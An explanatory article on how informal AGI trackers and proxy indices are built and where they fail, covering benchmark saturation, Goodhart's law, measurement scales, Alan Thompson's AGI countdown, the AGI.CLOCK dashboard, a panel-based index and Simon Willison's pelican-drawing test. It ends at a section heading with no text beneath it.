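# Measuring progress toward general AI with informal trackers and proxy indices

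## What is a capability tracker, and how is one built?

A capability tracker is a number or chart that summarises how capable artificial intelligence (AI) has become. Its maintainer updates it as new models appear. Many trackers also have an endpoint, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks. Nobody can measure general capability directly, so every tracker relies on proxies, which are measurable substitutes for it. The usual proxy is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Trackers otherwise have little in common, and even their units differ.

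| Kind of tracker | Who keeps it | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-kept percentage or dashboard | A single commentator or small site, as with Alan Thompson's countdown to AGI | Per cent of the way to AGI |
| Repeated informal test | Enthusiasts and researchers who give every new model the same task | A picture or an answer, which the keeper judges by eye |
| Human-abilities score | Academic groups working from psychologists' lists of mental abilities | Per cent of a full score across the list |
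| Statistical index | The research group Epoch AI, with its Epoch Capabilities Index | Points on a scale with an arbitrary zero |
| Task-length measure | METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, with its time horizons | Minutes or hours of a human expert's working time |

### Why people want one number

Most single benchmarks can't track progress for years because they saturate too quickly, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures how common this is across 60 text benchmarks. Its index compares the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best model's, s₅, with the gap that noise alone might produce. The index is exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE and SE is the standard error of the difference. It is near 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise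 and near 0 when the gap is large.

The method treats a benchmark of 1,600 questions as if it had 40, the square root of 1,600, so that very large tests do not dominate. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92%, the index is about 0.74, but it falls to about 0.01 if the fifth-best scores 80%.

Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or higher, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. The share was already 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and was 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. The exact count is uncertain because other reasonable settings of the index moved more than half of the benchmarks into a different class, although the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order. The index can also be high when the leading models' scores bunch together at any level, even if they are all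 stuck at 40%. Saturation can be good news, because if the test was sound, the models have mastered the task.

If a tracker pools many benchmarks, its maintainer can drop those that are no longer useful and still continue the trend line. Statisticians have long combined indicators in a similar way to rank countries on things like competitiveness. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) gives their reasons: readers find one figure easier to interpret than many separate ones, and they can follow it over time. The handbook also lists drawbacks that apply to AI. A single figure can hide a serious failing in one dimension, and people will fight over the weights.

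### Six steps, with an invented example

The OECD handbook has ten steps for building such an index. For AI trackers, these reduce to six: choose proxies, rescale them, weight and combine them, fix an end point, plot the result against release dates, and revise. Everyone who maintains a tracker takes these steps, even if they don't write them down. For example, someone who moves a dial from 60% to 65% after a product launch has implicitly chosen proxies and weights.

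Suppose a tracker's keeper chooses three benchmarks: a science quiz with four options per question, a set of programming tasks, and a set of office assignments that human graders mark out of 10. These benchmarks don't test vision, long-term memory or anything physical, so the finished tracker can't measure them either. Three models, A, B and C, come out a year apart.

The results are in different units, so the keeper **rescales** them. Guessing earns 25% on the quiz, so 25% becomes 0 and 100% stays at 100. A raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 60%. The keeper multiplies the office marks by 10 and leaves the programming percentages unchanged.

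| Model | Quiz | Programming | Office | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 |

The last column **weights and combines** the three benchmarks, here equally, and rises by a steady 20 points a year. That steadiness comes from the weights: with all the weight on the quiz, progress would slow (60, 80, 90), and with all of it on office work, the score would double every year (10, 20, 40). An average also lets a high score on one benchmark offset a low score on another, which is how Model C reaches 70 despite doing poor office work. If nobody had run Model B on the office assignments, the keeper would have to drop the model or estimate the missing score.

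Next the keeper **fixes an end point**. If AGI means a score of 100, full marks on every benchmark, then at 20 points a year it arrives eighteen months after Model C. But suppose human professionals score 80 on the quiz, 70 on programming and 90 on office work, an average of 80. A keeper who uses that average as the end point would expect AGI six months after Model C. A stricter keeper might require a model to match the professionals on each benchmark separately. Model C would then pass on the quiz and programming, but its office work score would be less than half the required 90.

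**Plotting** involves judgment because the keeper decides which models to include. If a small, cheap model scores 45 a few months after Model C, the line dips unless the chart shows only the best model so far.

Finally, the keeper has to **revise** the tracker. Model C's score of 90 on the quiz leaves little room for improvement, so the keeper replaces the quiz with a harder one, on which the three models score 0, 5 and 30. Their averages become 10, 25 and 50. The models haven't changed, but Model C's average has dropped 20 points, and the chart now shows progress accelerating instead of following a straight line. If the latest year's gain repeats, full marks are now two years away instead of eighteen months. Had the keeper rescored only Model C, the chart would show a year with no progress (30, 50, 50). The professionals' average also can't be used until somebody tests people on the new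 quiz. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that human baselines in general lose much of their use once a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one.

So a reader looking at a finished chart has three things to find out:

- Does it order models correctly?
- Do its steps mean equal amounts?
- Does its end point mean AGI?

A tracker only has to rank models correctly to help someone choose between two of them. It can support a claim that progress has sped up only if equal steps on its scale also represent equal gains in capability. Predicting a date for AGI requires both of these properties and a point on the scale that marks AGI.

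### Does it order models correctly?

The order can be only as good as the proxies. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what people take it to measure. For example, a benchmark of school word problems may be a good or poor proxy for "mathematical reasoning". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or error estimates when comparing results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

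The failures can be mundane. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score may not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Even perfectly valid benchmarks may not produce a single ranking of models. If the invented tracker included a Model D that scored 90 on the quiz, 20 on programming and 40 on office work, its average would be 50, the same as Model B's, though a programmer would want B and an office manager D. Any ranking of B against D therefore depends partly on how the tests are weighted. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, raises the general problem that a single linear scale of capability might not exist when one system does better on some tasks and worse on others. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at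 Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoid this problem by proposing a profile across ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, instead of a single score.

A score can also become less reliable once people care about it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that monetary statistics stopped tracking what central banks wanted to control once the banks adopted them as targets. Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that machine learning is unusually vulnerable to this problem, because training a model means optimising a measure as far as possible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) names three ways this happens with benchmarks: training on public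 data that contains the test items, reporting only favourable results, and tuning a model to the tastes of the people who rate it.

In the invented tracker, a developer who trains Model C on close copies of the programming tasks might raise that score from 80 to 95. The average would then rise from 70 to 75, even though the model would be no better at any other code. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how the largest mismatches between measure and goal are distributed. Even the weak form makes a tracker misleading, because its score keeps rising after the capability has stopped improving. Laboratories probably don't tune their models to a blogger's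 percentage, but the percentage has the same problem if it draws on benchmarks where they do compete.

### Do its steps mean equal amounts?

The standard terms for measurement scales come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale gives only the order, as with the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts, but zero is set by convention. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

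Celsius and Fahrenheit can show that two rises in temperature are equal, but not that one temperature is twice another. A day that warms from 10 to 20 to 30 degrees Celsius warms from 50 to 68 to 86 degrees Fahrenheit, so the two rises are equal on both scales. But 20 is double 10, while 68 is not double 50, so whether the day became "twice as hot" depends on the scale. Ratios of temperature are meaningful only on an absolute scale, which starts at the lowest possible temperature.

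Exam marks are a less reliable scale. A pupil who scores 50, 60 and then 70 has certainly improved. But the last ten marks may have come from harder questions than the ten before, in which case equal gains in marks reflect unequal gains in knowledge. Squaring the marks gives 2,500, 3,600 and 4,900, which keeps the order but makes the second gain larger than the first. If only the order of the marks is meaningful, neither version is more correct, and there is no fact about whether the pupil's progress sped up.

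Most benchmark scores resemble exam marks. Perrier classifies leaderboard rank as ordinal, a hypothetical capability score from item response theory as interval, and training time as ratio. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Researchers dispute whether its scores have the equal steps that an interval scale requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes both sides, including critics' objection that any order-preserving stretch of the ability scale gives an equally valid model.

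None of this rules out averaging benchmark scores. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal scores often gives useful results, and the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that his categories are a poor guide to data analysis. But the claims people draw from trackers require different kinds of scale. "Model C beats Model B" requires only a ranking. "Progress was faster this year" requires an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal differences in capability, and "halfway to AGI" also requires an agreed start and finish. "Twice as capable" requires a true zero of capability, which nobody has defined. Measuring task length in hours doesn't fully solve this, because although time has a true zero, a model that can manage tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable.

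### Does its end point mean AGI?

People have never agreed on what AGI is. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can work wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001. According to the Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the meaning has since narrowed. It once covered anything a person can do, including making coffee or fixing a car. Later definitions included only tasks done at a computer, and then only most of the economically valuable ones.

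"Human-level" is not a precise target because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, there is no agreement on which humans, tasks or resource budget it refers to. Burnell and colleagues specify the humans, proposing to compare models with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Even then, they describe two quite different levels a system might reach, the sample's median on all ten faculties or its 99th percentile on all ten.

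Whether the same evidence shows that AGI has arrived can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those that place systems on a ladder of levels, those that require a full profile of human abilities, and those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, and newer models might change individual verdicts, but the differences between verdicts come from the definitions. These differences also help explain how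 Daniela Amodei, president of the AI developer Anthropic, could suggest that some models already amount to a kind of AGI. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), she pointed to coding on a par with the company's top engineers.

Researchers disagree about whether a better definition would fix this. Burnell and colleagues expect that careful measurement against people will at least help. Aguilera Briones doubts that more evidence about capabilities can settle the argument, since rival definitions rest on different judgements about which abilities matter. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, arguing that researchers should replace the goal with more specific ones. A tracker can be defended under any of these positions as long as its keeper defines what "100%" means and admits that the definition is a choice.

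The choice of tests can move a forecast by nearly a decade. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* records two questions that were open in June 2022 on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions. One defined "weakly general" AI by a conversation test, a language-puzzle test, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. The other required a tougher two-hour conversation test, high marks across many academic subjects, hard programming problems, and the ability to assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions. The average forecast was October 2028 for the easier list and April 2038 for the harder one.

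## How do hand-kept AGI countdowns reach their numbers?

The keeper of a hand-kept countdown chooses what counts as evidence and decides how many points each new development is worth. Alan D. Thompson, an Australian consultant who writes a newsletter about AI, keeps one called *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* (2020–2026), a web page with a percentage at the top and a dated log of what changed it underneath. He puts the early research on computing and neural networks at 10%. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought the figure to 20% in August 2017, and GPT-3 brought it to 30% in November 2020. By July 2026, the figure was 98%.

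### A median human with a body

Thompson defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of a median human. He calls a machine at expert level in practically any field artificial superintelligence (ASI), and keeps a separate list for it, *Alan’s ASI checklist (first 50)*. But the countdown page also gives a stricter definition of AGI, as a machine that understands the world at least as well as "any human, in practically every field" and can act in it through a body. This conflicts with the median definition, because a machine that matches any human in practically every field must also match the experts, which is roughly what he means by ASI. Thompson appeals to the median when he defends the countdown against rivals, so the median seems the fairest standard for judging it.

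He describes the median human as a 30-year-old woman from India who works as a product manager, or perhaps in agriculture or medicine. She speaks two languages, has an IQ of about 100 and would score about 1050 out of 1600 on the SAT, the American college admission test. She can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but she can't build a house. A table on the page breaks this description into 15 abilities, including truthfulness and a sense of smell. Its columns run to 2026, but no formula connects the table to the percentage.

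The definition is unusual in requiring a body. One reader objected that Stephen Hawking lost the use of his body without losing any intelligence. Thompson replied that Hawking had two decades of ordinary movement and senses before his illness took hold, and that IQ tests for children involve handling blocks and other objects. These replies suggest that a body helps a mind develop, but they don't show that a mind needs one to count as general. Thompson made a better argument when he asked the same reader whether anything without a body could deal with a new physical situation. If "general" includes physical tasks such as fixing a tap, software alone can't qualify.

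### How an event becomes a number

Each entry in the log has a month, a summary, usually some links, and either a percentage or the label INFO, which Thompson uses for news that doesn't change the figure. He often explains why an event matters but rarely why it is worth one point rather than five. GPT-4 added six points in March 2023, taking the figure from 42% to 48%. Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, added eight. Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on several benchmarks, added one. In January 2026 the figure rose from 96% to 97% on the news that Google and Boston Dynamics planned to put Google's robotics models into the Atlas robot.

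Thompson sets his weights at his own discretion, and readers can see them only afterwards, in the sizes of the jumps. In a tracker with stated weights, like the invented one with three benchmarks, a reader who disagrees can change the weights and recompute the result. Of the 59 points Thompson added between December 2022 and July 2026, 17 came from entries about robots and 42 from entries about software. GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and its video generator Sora account for 24 points.

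Thompson never announced that software would count for more than twice as much as robotics, and he may never have decided that it should. Someone else who followed the same news but valued the two equally would have drawn a different curve, and the method offers no way to tell which of them was right.

Thompson also adds points for achievements without subtracting any for failures, so his figure can only rise or stay level. In January 2025, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, scored 38.1% on a test of computer use on which people scored 72.4%. Thompson recorded both scores and left the countdown at 88%. Because the figure cannot fall, its rise is weak evidence of anything, and only the pace of the rise could be informative.

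### The pace of 2023 and what became of it

| Date | Countdown | Pace since the previous row (points per year) | Event that brought it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 39% | | Gato (May 2022) |
| March 2023 | 48% | 36 | GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | 64% | 21 | FunSearch, a DeepMind system that found new mathematical results |
| November 2024 | 83% | 21 | Claude learns to operate a computer (October 2024) |
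| April 2025 | 94% | 26 | The home robot NEO works autonomously in a house |
| January 2026 | 97% | 4 | Google and Boston Dynamics announce their plan for Atlas |
| July 2026 | 98% | 2 | Gemini Robotics 2 controls a whole humanoid robot |

In the twelve months to the end of 2023, the countdown rose 25 points, from 39% to 64%. The obvious projection at that point was to assume the same rate for the remaining 36 points, which would take a little over 17 months and put AGI in about May 2025.

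Thompson posted projections of this sort from several of his readers. One reader gave the log to GPT-4 in June 2023 and got 18 July 2025. The same exercise in December 2023 gave 26 January 2025. Another reader fitted a polynomial curve in July 2023 and got October 2026, and another analysis, from October 2023, gave July 2026. The four forecasts used much the same data but spanned 21 months. All four dates have passed without the countdown reaching 100%. It was at 88% on 26 January 2025 and 94% on 18 July 2025.

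The straight line was fairly accurate for a year. It predicted 89% for December 2024, and Thompson's figure that month was 88%. After April 2025, the pace dropped from more than 20 points a year to about four, and later to two.

AI models kept improving after April 2025. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's statistical index, shows the best model's score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Those two scores don't show how much of the gain came after the countdown flattened, but Thompson's own log allows a more direct comparison. He added a point in July 2024, when DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but nothing a year later, when models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard. He also added nothing for xAI's Grok 4, although he called it the new state of the art, explaining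 that he would wait for further "average human-like capabilities", such as those of a robot.

So the definition is part of the explanation. Once a model does better than the median person at mathematics, further gains in mathematics shouldn't count, and from 2025 Thompson mostly applied that rule. The curve's slope changed when most of the points began to come from robots rather than software. Software accounted for 40 of the 49 points added from 2022 through o3 in December 2024, and robots accounted for eight of the next ten.

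Thompson's scale is capped at 100 points, and he had given out 88 by the end of 2024, which left 12 for everything robots still had to learn. In July 2023 he gave two points to RT-2, a DeepMind robot model that succeeded about 62% of the time in situations it hadn't seen before. In July 2026 he gave one point to Gemini Robotics 2, which can control an entire humanoid, tie knots and coordinate several robots on one job. He had only three points left to give by then, so the smaller award probably reflects the cap rather than an advance half as large.

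A more charitable reading is that the later part of the curve is accurate, because robots are still unreliable at physical tasks that a median human does reliably. Gemini Robotics 2 screwed in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts. But if physical skill is a large part of the gap between machines and the median human, then 88% was too high for December 2024. Either way, the countdown's slowdown is poor evidence that AI progress has slowed. At its recent pace of four points in the fifteen months to July 2026, the countdown would reach 100% in about March 2027, but there is no more reason to trust that date than the earlier ones.

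### Does Thompson keep to his own rules?

Thompson named some milestones in advance, so readers can check the log against them. At around 50%, a model should be helpful, honest and harmless, with a focus on truthfulness. At around 60%, a language model should be running a robot that moves and handles things autonomously. At around 80%, a machine should pass a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak: walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

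The 50% mark fits reasonably well. The countdown reached it in June 2023, based on a Harvard method for steering a model's internal activity towards truthful answers. However, the method was a research technique, and models continued to generate false claims.

Thompson's main reason for moving his countdown past 60% doesn't match the condition he had set. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, he noted that language models still had no bodies and that the countdown required one "to get to 60%". In December 2023 he raised the figure from 56% to 61% for Gemini Ultra, which could take in images, audio and video but was not a robot. His main reason was its score of 90.04% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the same entry he put average humans at 34.5% on that exam and labelled this the AGI level, with experts at 89.8% as the ASI level. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4%, far above the average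 human, so by his own labels he moved the AGI countdown five points for an ASI result. He had already logged several experiments that joined language models to robots, including Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot, so he may have thought the condition was met, but he didn't write that down.

The same thing happened at 80%. The countdown went from 76% to 81% in September 2024 because of o1, a text-based reasoning model that reached the practical maximum on major benchmarks and got full marks on Thompson's own trick questions. Earlier that month, the company 1X had released videos of its NEO robot making coffee in an unfamiliar house, which resembled the 80% milestone. Thompson logged the videos as INFO, questioned whether the robot had found its way around the tools, and gave no points.

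Thompson has been stricter about furniture assembly. In his July 2026 entry for Gemini Robotics 2, he wrote that the IKEA test "remains open" because driving screws is a core part of the job and the robot was less reliable than a median human at screwing in a bulb.

Even so, the requirements for the last few points are unclear. In February 2025 Thompson wrote that the countdown would hit 100% as soon as multimodal models were combined with humanoid bodies. In April 2026 he described a method for letting models keep learning after training as a stepping stone, and wrote that moving the countdown further required a definitive breakthrough in that kind of learning. He moved the figure three months later, mainly for robot dexterity, though he mentioned that the new robot model could adapt to a different body from fewer than 200 examples. The abilities table adds taste and smell. A machine might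 meet any one of these conditions without the others, so Thompson could reasonably declare AGI on several different days.

### What the log does well

Most of these criticisms are possible only because Thompson publishes his reasons. Many people have said AGI is close, but few have left a dated series of estimates that others can check against events. He also seems not to revise old figures. A March 2025 copy of the countdown has the same percentages as the November 2026 version for the period both cover. He made only small changes to the entries, later inserting one on a smell sensor at the existing 88% and removing a note about a rumour.

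Thompson has also shown restraint in raising his figure. In March 2026, Mark Gubrud, who coined the term AGI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, each announced that AGI had arrived. Ali Ghodsi of the software company Databricks agreed in May. Thompson recorded all three statements as INFO and kept the figure at 97%.

The log's breadth is an advantage over trackers that draw only on text benchmarks. It records that in 2026 a robot hand with a sense of touch averaged 65% across twelve delicate tasks, such as moving eggs, compared with 35% for the best earlier system. It also records that a humanoid could pick things up from a shelf about three times in four, but from the floor less than half the time. These results are more useful than the single point they may or may not have added to the countdown.

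The headline percentage is appealing because it is easy to read, but that simplicity can mislead. In October 2025 it stood at 95%, while Hendrycks and colleagues, using a definition of AGI that Thompson rejects, scored GPT-5 at 58%. A reader who saw only the first number would think much less was left to do than one who saw only the second.

### A dashboard that reached 100%

AGI.CLOCK is a dashboard that updates automatically instead of relying on a keeper's monthly judgement. Every day it fetches benchmark scores and compares the best AI result on each of six benchmarks with an "expert human" line. Its makers define AGI as passing all six lines at once. On 13 June 2026, the dashboard read 100%, while Thompson's countdown was at 97%.

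The index is a weighted average of progress on each benchmark, with progress capped at 100%. If progress means the AI score divided by the human line, the sum looks like this:

| Benchmark | Best AI score | "Expert human" line | AI score ÷ line | Credit after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI v2 (abstract puzzles) | 85% | 85% | 1.00 | 100% |
| SWE-Bench (fixing real software bugs) | 95% | 92% | 1.03 | 100% |
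| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 47.6% | 5% | 9.52 | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 94.6% | 69.3% | 1.37 | 100% |
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 89.6% | 85% | 1.05 | 100% |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 91.6% | 78% | 1.17 | 100% |

The cap keeps a huge lead in mathematics from hiding a failure elsewhere. Without it, and with equal weights, the index would be about 252%, mostly because of FrontierMath. But once every benchmark reaches the cap, the index can't rise any further, so even a model that got every question right on all six would score 100%. The weights also stop mattering, because any weighted average of the six capped scores is 100%.

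The countdown's number therefore depends entirely on its human-level thresholds, and the one for FrontierMath is very low. A model gets full credit for solving 5% of the problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes an attempt to measure human performance. About forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts worked in eight teams on 23 of the problems, with internet access and four and a half hours. The average team solved 19%, and at least one team solved 35%.

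Those problems were harder on average than the full benchmark, and reweighting for difficulty raised the two figures to about 30% and 52%. The write-up gives a human baseline between 30% and 50%, but with doubts about the adjustment, because the same correction would have given the contest's AI model about 37% on the full benchmark, where it actually scored 19%.

A realistic baseline would mostly have changed the date when AI got full credit. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. That was five times AGI.CLOCK's baseline, but it would have got only 72% credit against a baseline of 35%. By June 2026, the best score was 47.6%, which beat most plausible baselines and would have got 95% credit against a baseline of 50%, the top of Epoch AI's range.

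The ARC-AGI line is harder to judge because the best score exactly equals it. LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2*, a page on the site that supplies the dashboard's data, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in first place with 0.850. The dashboard counts this tie as a pass, even though the rule is that AI must surpass the human line. The 85% line also differs from the human results reported by ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark. Its human testers averaged 60%, and each task was solved by at least two people, which it reports as a panel score of 100%. AGI.CLOCK's makers may have taken their line from the 85% threshold that ARC Prize set for a $700,000 prize.

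These choices affect the average much less than they affect the verdict. With the ARC-AGI threshold at 100%, the FrontierMath threshold at 50% and equal weights, the index would fall only to about 97%. But scores on two of the six benchmarks would be below their thresholds, so the announcement that AI had passed every threshold would be wrong. If the ARC-AGI threshold were instead the 60% human average, AI would pass it comfortably.

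The choice of benchmarks matters more than any of this arithmetic. Two of the six test programming and two test academic knowledge, and none involves a body or months of continuous work. The dashboard also takes the best AI score on each benchmark separately, so the six best scores could come from six different models, none of them general. AGI.CLOCK removes the keeper's discretion over each month's news, but its makers exercised just as much discretion once, at the start, when they chose the tests and the lines. A visitor who sees only a large 100% is less likely to notice those choices.

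### Asking a panel instead

A third approach combines many people's judgements. In *Frontier Watch*, Caruso (2026) introduces a Singularity Index that estimates how far AI has come toward superintelligence, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the threshold. Respondents review the evidence on leading models and score five areas independently, so that they don't anchor on one another. Reasoning carries the most weight, and the other areas are the trajectory of capabilities, autonomy, AI's ability to improve itself, and infrastructure and computing power. The published result is the median and spread of the scores, and Caruso requires at least ten qualified respondents.

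Using the median limits the effect of one extreme answer on the index. Suppose five people give 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The median is 0.5, and it stays there if the last person changes 0.9 to 1.0. But a change of panel can still move it. If the person who gave 0.3 drops out and a newcomer gives 0.7, the median rises to 0.6 although nobody has changed their mind and AI hasn't improved. Caruso says the selection of experts most needs criticism, and also admits that respondents may share the same mistakes and that the superintelligence threshold has no precise definition. If respondents picture different end points, part of the spread in their answers will reflect different meanings of superintelligence rather than different views of current models.

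The index also scores computing power, which developers use to make AI more capable. Building many new data centres could therefore raise the index before any model had improved.

Caruso justifies the project by arguing that people who run AI companies profit when others believe their predicted dates for AGI. Q16 PBC, the company behind Frontier Watch, therefore asked that volunteers for its quarterly panel not work at any of the laboratories it assesses. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it also excludes the people most likely to have used the laboratories' unreleased models. Caruso discloses that Q16 sells a paid version of the analysis. The company scheduled the first full cycle for October 2026. In July 2026 Caruso still described the public reading as preliminary, so the index has no track record yet to compare with Thompson's.

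## What can one informal test, repeated on every model, show?

Someone who maintains a countdown to general AI has to decide how a chatbot's exam scores compare with a robot's ability to grip objects. A simpler kind of tracker avoids that problem by keeping the task fixed. Its creator chooses an unusual task, gives it to every new model in the same words, and compares the results.

### A pelican and an otter

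The best-known example began in October 2024, when the software developer Simon Willison gave 16 models the instruction "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" (*Pelicans on a bicycle*, 2024). An SVG file stores a picture as text instructions for drawing shapes, so a model that only writes text can still produce one. Willison likes pelicans, and he doubted that any such file existed for the models to learn from. In the talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, he explained that the task is also hard because the parts of a bicycle have to join up in the right places, pelicans are difficult to draw, and a pelican's body doesn't suit cycling.

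Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and teaches at the Wharton School, has a similar test for image generators, which make pictures directly. Mollick (2025), in *The recent history of AI in 32 otters*, traces it to a flight about two years earlier with his teenage daughter, whose favourite animal was the otter. The wifi had been down, and he typed "otter on a plane using wifi" just as it came back. He claims only that the prompt became one of his regular tests of progress in image generation. His series goes back to 2021, before he had thought of the prompt. An advantage of such a simple test is that anyone can try it on an older system that still runs.

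Willison called his first pelicans junk. In November 2025, *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* still called the best models' attempts "laughably awful", and few models could get the bicycle the right shape. Willison's favourite was by GPT-5, with all the right parts and a bird that was clearly pedalling. Three months later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drew one with a fish in the basket that was good enough to use as an illustration. By November 2026 the faults were small, and Willison's main complaint about Claude Fable 5.2's best pelican was that the pouch didn't quite line up with the beak.

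Part of the test's appeal is its low price. The simplest pelican from Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cost 2.25 cents and took ten seconds, and even the most elaborate one from GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than a dollar. Anyone can see whether the bicycle's wheels join the frame, and Willison often posts a picture the day a model comes out.

### Do better models draw better pelicans?

*Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus* (Willison, 2026) describes the test as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models. But Willison also reported, from impression rather than calculation, that better pelicans had mostly come from more useful models. There were exceptions. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), he thought Gemini 3 drew the best pelican of November 2025, although most practitioners considered Claude Opus 4.5 the best model.

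A much bigger exception came in April 2026, when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 21-gigabyte model running on Willison's laptop, drew a better pelican than Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong twice. Willison very much doubted that the laptop model was more capable. To see whether its developer had trained it to draw pelicans, he used up one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle, and again preferred Qwen's drawing.

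That verdict was partly a matter of taste. Qwen's flamingo had sunglasses, a bow tie and a lot of charisma, but the spokes on its unicycle were too long. Willison found Opus's flamingo competent and slightly dull, but a stricter judge might have picked it. A month later he said the pelican test had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

Willison had already tried handing the judging to a model for his June 2025 talk. He ran 500 match-ups between about 30 pelican drawings, asking GPT-4.1 Mini to choose the better one each time and give a reason. He used the results to build a ranking like the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The judging cost 18 cents, and he acknowledged that a better model might have judged better.

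Thirty drawings make 435 possible pairs, and over 500 match-ups each drawing appeared about 33 times. That gives a fairly stable ranking of the drawings by GPT-4.1 Mini's preferences. But if a model's drawing happened to be bad, judging it 33 times only makes it more certain that the drawing was bad. The ranking also compares only pelican drawings, so it can't show whether the models that draw them well are good at anything else.

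Willison's later posts allow a rough check of that, because he often quotes scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into an index. In November 2026 he compared three members of Google's Gemini 4 family:

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Willison's order of the pelicans | Cost of the pelican at "high" effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 1st | 20.31 cents |
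| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 2nd | 14.55 cents |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 54 | 3rd | 3.99 cents |

Ranking the models by their pelicans puts the weakest one last but reverses the top two, whose one-point gap on the index may not mean much. Larger gaps are easier to see in the drawings. Mistral Large 3 scored 9 on the index and drew what Willison called a terrible pelican, while its successor scored 38 and drew a good one. Among leading models, the drawings can give the wrong order. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 but put both of the bird's legs on the same side of the frame, a mistake that Gemini 4 Argon, with 53, didn't make. The test can therefore tell a poor model from a good one, but there is little reason to trust it to rank two good ones.

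Luck makes close comparisons even harder. If a model gets the bicycle frame right half the time, publishing the best of four attempts instead of a single one raises the chance of a proper frame from 50% to about 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). Willison now usually generates one pelican at each level of reasoning effort a model offers. Fable 5.2 has five levels and Mistral Large 4 has two, so comparing only their best pictures favors Fable. (Fable's highest level used 128,000 tokens, the units of text that models process, and returned no picture.) Willison reduces the problem by publishing the other drawings too.

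An informal test can also mislead because of errors in the tester's own setup. In August 2026 Willison reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash had produced an invalid file, then found that the bug was in his own display tool.

### Have developers trained for the pelican?

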